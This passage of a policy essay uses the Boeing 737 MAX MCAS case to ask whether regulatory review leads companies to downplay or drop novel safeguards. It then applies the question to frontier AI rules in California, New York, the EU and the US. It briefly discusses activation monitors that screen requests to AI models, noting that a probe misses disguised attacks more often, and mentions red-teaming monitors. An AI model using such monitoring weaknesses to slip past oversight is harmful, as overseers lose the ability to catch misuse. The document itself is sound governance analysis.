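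Boeing then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version had none of these protections.

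### What extra training would have cost

At the FAA, certification engineers decided whether Boeing's design met the safety rules, and the Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much extra training pilots needed. The FAA grades this training from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than Level B, which they could complete on a computer.

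In a 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The House committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, a figure that appears to include 115 planes Southwest had only an option to buy. In January 2020, Southwest had only three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots.

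Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course, but the FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016. In February 2015, Mark Forkner, a senior technical pilot at Boeing, asked the programme's leaders to intervene with the Aircraft Evaluation Group because the group would not give a preliminary view before completing its tests. He wrote that this "carries tremendous risk to the Program". Boeing therefore faced regulatory uncertainty, but it had increased its own risk by promising customers a result that only the FAA could grant.

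### The meeting in 2013

In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. The problem, according to an entry in a company database, was that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The entry included a recommendation to look into dropping the name and presenting the software as a revision of Speed Trim, an existing function that also adjusts the stabiliser.

According to an email summarising the discussion, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan. The FAA routinely delegated such work, and by November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

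These notes are unusually strong evidence of motive, but they do not show that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it "new". MCAS was also technically part of the Speed Trim system. The committee accepted that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, but objected to how Boeing had described it. The committee also acknowledged that no senior officials attended the meeting.

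Two outside investigations suggest that the description affected the review. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely activate, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments. It concluded that if FAA staff had fully understood the software, they would probably have required an issue paper, which the agency uses to work through unusual features of a design. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The panel thought an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

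### A stronger version and a shorter manual

MCAS was originally supposed to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On the morning of 30 March, the programme's leaders approved a version that could activate at these lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

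A few hours later, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, though the timing looks suspicious. In March 2022, a federal jury acquitted him of fraud charges arising from the MAX.

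Some people at the FAA learned about the stronger version. Boeing says it told the agency several times that MCAS would now work at low speed, and FAA staff observed it during test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or an early safety assessment to include the change. The FAA then delegated final approval of two relevant safety analyses to Boeing and certified the plane in March 2017.

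In 2015, the Aircraft Evaluation Group listed six systems on the MAX that might require simulator training, and MCAS was not among them. The group did not learn of the MCAS redesign until after the first crash, so it set the training requirement with an outdated and much milder version in mind. This may be the most serious consequence of how Boeing communicated, because the group could not reconsider its decision without knowing that MCAS had changed.

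Boeing also had a test result that might have changed the FAA's view. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing to report the finding.

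Some Boeing engineers had identified the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, engineers discussed whether a false reading could set it off and decided that no redesign was necessary.

### The crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the plane's nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

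Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations if the pilot had not countered them. Their final report also said that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. By choosing to describe the two as one function, Boeing had therefore left out information that could have helped the Lion Air pilots.

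It is less clear that disclosure would have saved the second plane. Boeing sent airlines a message explaining MCAS on 10 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. According to the House committee, the Ethiopian pilots correctly diagnosed the problem but still could not recover. A federal appeals court ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026), attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation fits the first crash better than the second, where the design itself seems to have been the larger problem.

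### The criminal case

In January 2021, the US government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group (Department of Justice, *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if the company complied. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of those who died.

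Boeing's admission was narrower than the House report's criticisms. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021), Boeing admitted concealing information about changes to MCAS from the group that set pilot training. The admission is strong evidence about the 2016 redesign, but it does not show that the 2013 plan to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim was a crime.

The case then went on for another five years:

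- **January 2024:** A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight two days before the agreement was due to expire, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts.
- **May 2024:** The Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing fraud.
- **July to December 2024:** Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal.
- **May 2025:** The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial measures.
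- **November 2025:** The judge dismissed the charge.
- **March 2026:** The Fifth Circuit rejected a challenge by victims' families.
- **May 2026:** The court refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reports.

Boeing therefore has not been convicted in the case, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaks the new agreement. Civil claims continue, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial over damages.

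The sums involved help explain why the threat of punishment did not deter Boeing. The 2021 criminal penalty was smaller than what Boeing stood to lose under its contract with Southwest alone. Most of the $2.5 billion was compensation that Boeing would probably never have paid without the crashes. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no violation of FAA rules. The expected penalty in the decision rule set out earlier was therefore probably small for a misleading description unless a plane crashed, and Boeing's engineers had persuaded themselves that MCAS was safe.

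### Evasion and avoidance on the same plane

Boeing feared that describing MCAS as a new function might bring extra scrutiny and pilot training. The case is a poor example of review keeping a beneficial feature out of a product, because Boeing added MCAS to meet the FAA's handling requirements and would have needed another way to meet them without it. The software was also dangerous, and closer review might have forced Boeing to fix it.

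Easier requirements would have weakened Boeing's motive to play down MCAS, but they could also have removed a useful protection, since Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020. The case therefore supports stronger scrutiny at least as much as lighter review. The FAA might have reduced the uncertainty by deciding earlier what training pilots needed, but if it had decided on simulator training, Boeing would still have faced the cost.

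The MAX does offer one example of avoidance, involving a feature called synthetic airspeed. Planes normally measure their speed from air pressure, using small tubes that can become blocked. Synthetic airspeed is a backup that estimates speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack. Boeing already used it on the 787, and in 2014 an internal document listed it among eight recommended changes to the 737 to prevent pilots from losing control.

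Boeing left synthetic airspeed out of the 737 MAX. A technical pilot had warned in 2013 that making it standard would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". An engineer later complained internally that managers had rejected the feature three times because of its cost and possible effect on training. These records show that expected review influenced the decision, though not whether Boeing would have paid for the feature otherwise. The House committee thought the feature might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed.

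The obstacle to synthetic airspeed was that pilots would have had to learn a different emergency procedure. The FAA had seen the technology before, so better guidance for novel mechanisms would not have removed that obstacle. A regulator also could not responsibly waive the training if pilots needed it.

Boeing also waited until after the Lion Air crash to tell the FAA and its customers that a warning did not work on most MAX planes. The warning was supposed to alert pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on planes with an optional angle-of-attack display, and less than 20% of the planes delivered before the crash had one. Boeing identified the fault in 2017, and one of its employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety,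 but airlines' manuals described a feature that most of their planes lacked.

### Optional instruments in small aircraft

Angle-of-attack displays were also rare in small private aircraft, where the cost of approval was a more direct obstacle. Pilots usually avoid stalls by watching their airspeed, but the speed at which a plane stalls changes with its weight and how steeply it turns. An angle-of-attack indicator shows more directly how close the wing is to stalling, which is particularly useful near the ground, where a pilot has little height to recover.

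Military and large civil aircraft had used angle-of-attack indicators for years before the FAA simplified their approval for small aircraft in February 2014. The FAA said then that the effort and cost of getting permission to install them had limited their use in small aircraft, which acknowledged that its own approval process had discouraged adoption. The indicators were optional, so a manufacturer or owner could avoid the cost of approval by not installing one. Manufacturers also sold few of each type of small aircraft, so they had few sales over which to spread that cost. Amateur builders, whose aircraft do not need the same equipment approvals, could already install the indicators.

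Under the 2014 policy, a manufacturer could build an indicator to a published industry standard and send the FAA a letter certifying that it had done so. One FAA office handled the applications to keep decisions consistent. The indicator could supplement the required instruments but not replace them. In 2016, the FAA introduced a similar route for other optional safety equipment in small aircraft. Like the uncredited pumps in a nuclear plant, these devices could add protection without meeting the strictest standards.

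The FAA's reforms show that it considered approval an obstacle, but not how many more owners bought indicators or how many accidents the change prevented. Comparing accident counts before and after 2014 could not establish the number prevented, because pilots' training and other cockpit equipment were also changing, and owners who choose to buy a safety instrument may already be more careful than average. A better test would compare similar aircraft with and without indicators, accounting for how much each flew.

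The FAA could relax its review of these indicators partly because they only give information. A faulty one can mislead a pilot, but the pilot still has the required instruments and full control of the plane. MCAS used the same kind of measurement to move the tail, so a false reading could put the plane into a dive. Although both were added to help prevent stalls, it would have been reckless to review MCAS as lightly as the indicators.

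## What AI developers must file, and who judges their safeguards

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not need a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States or the European Union, unlike makers of drugs, heart implants or airliners. They mostly publish or submit documents about how they manage severe risks, and they face legal penalties for false statements and broken commitments. A new safeguard can therefore create legal risk even though nobody has to approve it before release.

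New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other rules in this table already apply.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Who reads it | What can follow | Effect of adding a novel safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public safety framework and transparency report, plus confidential risk summaries | The public, the state's emergency office and its attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No approval needed, but a published commitment becomes binding |
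| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, in more detail | The public and a new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, but the office could ask for more |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators | Questions, fines or limits on sale | The safeguard becomes part of what the AI Office assesses |
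| US voluntary review | The model itself | Officials from several agencies | No stated legal consequence | Unknown, because the criteria are secret |

### California: commitments that developers write themselves

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), enacted in September 2025, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

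A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. Three concern safeguards directly: how the company applies them, how it decides before release whether they are adequate, and how it uses outsiders to test them. The law does not require any particular safeguard. When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The company can include all this in a system card, the longer report that developers often publish with a model.

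No agency has to approve these documents. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the law does not specify whether a safeguard that fails for a month counts as one violation or many.

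Adding a novel safeguard therefore does not trigger a review. It may not even trigger a filing, because each developer's framework sets out how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Naming the safeguard in the framework has more serious consequences, because a company that promises to run a particular monitor on all traffic and later switches it off may have broken its framework. The company can change the promise without permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This burden is much lighter than the one Pfizer faced when it needed regulators' approval to adjust its production sensors, but it still gives a company a reason to promise "appropriate monitoring" without giving details.

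*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. As the guide describes the law, the state trusts companies to design and disclose their own practices, but government bodies have the power to check them. A developer can't yet know how closely anyone will check a description of an unfamiliar safeguard.

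The law also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could therefore disclose that it uses a monitor but redact the threshold at which the monitor blocks a request. This weakens the argument that a company must stay silent about its safeguards to keep attackers from learning how they work.

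The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is aimed at conduct like Boeing's, where a company's description leaves out a danger. It less clearly covers a company that describes an effective safeguard too vaguely, since readers would then probably underestimate the company's precautions. The law protects employees who report violations, which raises the chance of discovery (q in the decision rule). But if an omission breaks no rule, discovery does the company little harm.

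Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies turn the industry's best practices into binding standards, because the campaign group considers voluntary commitments too weak. Such standards could also reduce regulatory uncertainty, since a company would know what a good monitor has to achieve. But standards based on current practice could leave out a safeguard that nobody uses yet.

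### New York: similar duties, with room for more

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that version required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The state then replaced it with a text modelled on California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

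The final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* mainly requires a company to describe its approach accurately and follow it. This is more predictable than the duty to act reasonably that it replaced, but it may give companies less reason to adopt good safeguards. Under the earlier duty, a company that left out an effective monitor might have had to defend that decision in court.

New York still goes further than California in several ways. In New York, a framework must describe the company's approach "in detail". Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than California's 15 days, although both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. A large developer must also file a statement about its ownership and pay a share of the new oversight office's costs, but neither requirement depends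 on its safeguards.

The office's power to write rules matters more for novel mechanisms. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks, while California's emergency office has no comparably broad power. A company that describes a new monitor in January 2027 therefore cannot be sure what New York will ask about it a year later. It also cannot be sure the law will survive, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

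### Europe: outside evaluation, with a lighter route for familiar models

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter.

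A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model and its safeguards. It must also have qualified, independent evaluators test a new frontier model. The code recommends giving the evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. Where appropriate, they should also get access to the model's activations and to a version with few safeguards. An evaluator with that access could examine an activation monitor much more closely than someone reading a Californian transparency report.

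The possible penalties are also larger. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

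A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show compliance another way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. The Commission thus openly links an unfamiliar approach to more review, but this applies to a company's whole method of compliance. A signatory can still adopt a new safeguard without leaving the code.

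The code places fewer requirements on a model if the developer can show that it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already shown to comply. The developer then does not need outside evaluators and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, does not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the comparison uses benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the models' architecture. Usually only the developer of the earlier model has enough information to make this comparison, so established companies get most of the benefit.

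This resembles the FDA's clearance of devices based on their similarity to older ones, but the words "or safer" are important. A developer that adds a monitor and keeps all its existing safeguards should still qualify, because the addition gives no reason to think the model has become more dangerous. Qualifying is harder when a developer replaces a safeguard, for example by swapping a large language model that screens requests for a cheap activation probe. The two versions may get identical scores on tests of the underlying model's capabilities, but those tests don't measure whether the probe catches as many attacks. The company would have to produce separate evidence or accept outside evaluation. The lighter route could therefore encourage companies to keep an old safeguard even when a new one is better.

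### Washington: a voluntary review with unpublished rules

The US federal government has no comparable law. Its review rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary process with these steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks that measure how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber-attacks, and set a threshold.
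2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

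The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the process voluntary in form but notes that it creates lasting mechanisms, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further, calling it a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text does not support that description, since companies can legally refuse to take part. But refusing could damage a company's relationship with an important customer, and outsiders cannot tell how much pressure officials apply.

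The White House went over the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August. The public knows about it mainly through unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Various officials will carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They want companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

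During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. This could be expensive for a company that uses its newest model to write code or do research. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) observes that earlier proposals often overlooked such internal use. The restriction may therefore make the public safer but also give companies a reason to avoid the review, regardless of which safeguards a model has.

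### Reasons for secrecy, and objections to it

The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so the case for secrecy has to come mostly from the order, which treats advanced cyber capabilities as a matter of national security and calls for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property. There is a good argument for keeping at least the test questions secret, because if the NSA published them, a company could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills worried the agency most.

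In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation because the process could give officials power to restrict public access to important technology. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help those companies influence their regulator and could harm smaller competitors. They added that Congress needed to see the framework to write good legislation.

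The letter is hard to dismiss as partisan because its signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. But most were advocacy groups and think tanks, and the letter included no example of a company that had dropped or hidden a safeguard. It is good evidence that the process lacks public accountability, but it provides little evidence about whether the process deters companies from adopting or disclosing safeguards.

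Nolan reports that some smaller developers working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them for review. Exclusion would spare them the review, but they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

### What developers cannot learn from a secret test

The 30-day limit makes the length of the review fairly predictable, but a developer outside the briefings does not know what the benchmarks measure, where the threshold is, or what officials may ask for if a model crosses the threshold. This is a clearer case of regulatory uncertainty than most cases in medicine or nuclear power, where companies could read the rules and argue about what they meant.

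Secrecy also stops companies from learning from one another's reviews. A company gains little from the waiting game described earlier if it cannot see how the first company fared. But without a public precedent from the first review, each newcomer starts with the same uncertainty, while companies that have already been reviewed know what to expect. This supports the coalition's warning about smaller developers.

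The hidden criteria concern capabilities more than safeguards, however. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a monitor may stop customers from using that skill in an attack, but the model still has the skill when the monitor is off. The monitor makes no difference if the NSA tests the bare model, but if officials test the nearly finished product, it may lower the score, or they may try to get around it. A developer that doesn't know which version will be tested, or how, cannot estimate V, the value of having the reviewer credit its monitor. This uncertainty may weaken the incentive to build a monitor, but it is different from fearing that the monitor itself will cause a delay.

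A separate, voluntary White House accord deals with safeguards more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

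Auditors may become the first outsiders in the United States to judge many of these companies' safeguards systematically. But the companies choose their auditors and write their own standards, and the accord sets no deadline for the audits. An auditor who has never seen an activation monitor could ask for a lot of evidence or accept the company's description, and nothing published so far indicates which is more likely.

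### Bills that would give the government power to refuse

Several proposals would bring the United States closer to approval regulation, but none had become law by early December 2026. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the version introduced in July, which required model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size. That version was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version would leave stronger state laws in place and let a regulator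 in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, had not formally joined the revised bill.

Hashim and colleagues describe two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

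Under the MONITOR Act, an unfamiliar safeguard could delay a whole model, just as a new ingredient can delay a drug. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside a company would probably discover a monitor even if the company didn't disclose it. If the evaluators were unpredictable, the company might drop a marginal safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding standards, so companies would be free to try new methods but unsure what a verifier would accept.

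In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious bills they counted in December.

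A law could also make refusals rare, for instance by requiring the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. That alone would not make review predictable, because if evaluators did not need a licence, a company would have little assurance that they understood its safeguards.

### The activity monitor under two rules

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which has a monitor that reads a model's activations, is about to release a new model and is covered by both SB 53 and the EU code. The decision rule then needs one more term, d, which the company subtracts when it claims the monitor. This term is the expected cost of being held later to a written commitment.

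In California, a company that claims the monitor faces no delay and no risk of refusal, so m and r are zero. The law gives no formal credit for the monitor, so V is also zero unless customers care about it. The main risk is legal. If the company promises to run the monitor, an outage or an unannounced change may violate its framework. The company also has to describe the monitor's performance carefully. The probe in the opening example missed disguised attacks far more often than short attack requests, so publishing only the figure for short requests could be misleading.

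If the company does not rely on the monitor to fulfil its framework, it can probably lawfully omit the monitor from its filings. Suppose there is a 10% chance that claiming the monitor will eventually lead to a $1 million fine. Then d is $0.1 million, and the company is better off by that amount if it doesn't mention the monitor. This is too little to make a company abandon a useful monitor. It may be enough to make a lawyer prefer vague wording, but a modest gain in reputation would make disclosure the better choice.

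In Europe, a new frontier model will normally go through outside evaluation anyway, so the monitor adds only the time needed to examine it. The monitor can also help show that the model's risks are acceptable. Omitting it from the report to the AI Office is riskier than omitting it in California, because the report is supposed to cover the company's safeguards and the fines are much larger. The company is therefore likely to be better off if it claims the monitor as a safeguard.

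The result changes if the company is only updating an existing model and wants to replace its old screening system with the probe. The old system already satisfies the AI Office, so the company gets no extra credit for the probe and benefits mostly from lower running costs. If the company cannot easily show that the probe is as safe, it may need a month of outside evaluation that it could otherwise avoid. Replacing one commitment with another adds little exposure, so d is zero.

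In this invented example, a month's delay costs $2 million and a refusal costs $10 million, as in the earlier one. The penalty for an omission in Europe is $20 million, and the company has a 20% chance of being caught.

| Invented case | B | V | m | r | d | Claim | Use silently | Leave out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, new model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 0 | Use silently |
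| EU, monitor added to a new model | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 10.5 | 6 | 0 | Claim |
| EU, probe replaces an old safeguard | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Keep the old safeguard |

The last case is avoidance, which can happen even if the probe is safer. A recognised way to compare the two safeguards could change the company's decision. If that method cut the delay to two weeks and the chance of refusal to 5%, claiming the probe would be worth $0.5 million, and the company would switch.

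## What AI developers have disclosed, withheld and changed

Under the decision rule, a Californian developer with a new activation monitor has a slight reason to leave it out of its filings, while a European developer will often do better to claim it. No published study appears to have directly tested whether AI developers behave this way, and no internal AI company records comparable to Boeing's meeting notes on MCAS appear to have become public. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns what developers publish, because outsiders can count that.

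### What managers planned after reading about regulation

The study closest to an experiment on this question predates ChatGPT. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 1,000 managers in the United States for *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. They showed randomly chosen managers different proposed AI regulations, then asked about ethical issues and plans for using AI. They wrote in a Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, that they were interested in the mere prospect of regulation as well as in existing rules.

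Cuéllar and colleagues found that managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and intended to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues. But these managers were less inclined to adopt AI, and the extra spending would come at the expense of training employees to use AI and buying AI software.

The greater interest in safety is evidence against avoidance. The drop in adoption is less reassuring, because some AI products are safety mechanisms, such as software that warns of a failing machine. The result is weak evidence about a frontier developer in 2026, because the managers were mostly deciding whether to use AI rather than how to build it, and they reported intentions about AI in general rather than about any particular safeguard.

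Research inside companies supports the same conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of empirical work, cites several studies in which existing or expected regulation helped staff win investment in responsible AI. Staff presented the work as a condition of operating in regulated markets, and this argument was most effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Expected review can therefore raise a safeguard's value to a company before any reviewer has seen it. But a compliance department may prefer to pay for measures it knows a regulator will recognise, so the extra money may not reach novel ones.

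### Changes after release

A developer can alter a model's safeguards after release by changing a filter, the model's hidden instructions, or the rules that determine which model answers a request. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could track such changes. They used public documents and ordinary customer access to score nine companies that sell access to their own models.

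The nine companies earned an average of 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. Eight kept a public log of changes, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety, such as a new filter or a different policy on refusing requests. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. Model names were also little help in identifying versions. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

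A company could add an activation monitor after release without its customers ever hearing about it. That isn't good evidence that companies fear review, because a log with no entries for filters omits familiar ones as well as novel ones. Abraham and Bucknall also measured only what companies disclosed, so they could not count the safeguards that companies had changed without saying so. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

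The study weakens the excuse that developers can't disclose changes to their models because tracking them is technically impractical. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. One of them, Replicate, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can check later that nothing has changed.

Broader measures of openness have also worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the latest edition of a project that scores developers on how much they disclose. The first edition, in 2023, rated ten companies on 100 indicators using public information. For the second, in 2024, researchers asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and some of the information had not been public before. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, describes the trend across all the editions as an initial improvement followed by a decline.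 Abraham and Bucknall note that disclosure about models already in use was among the weakest areas in the 2025 edition.

The improvement in 2024 shows that companies will sometimes disclose more when asked by an outsider with no power to punish them. The later decline came before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so penalties under that law cannot have caused it directly. But companies may have been preparing for the law or for European rules.

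### Models that developers use themselves

Outsiders know even less about the models that developers use internally to write code, run experiments and generate training data. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report, among other things, which monitors they run on these models, whether they have tried to fool those monitors, and how many changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. The paper has no figures on how many developers already report these things.

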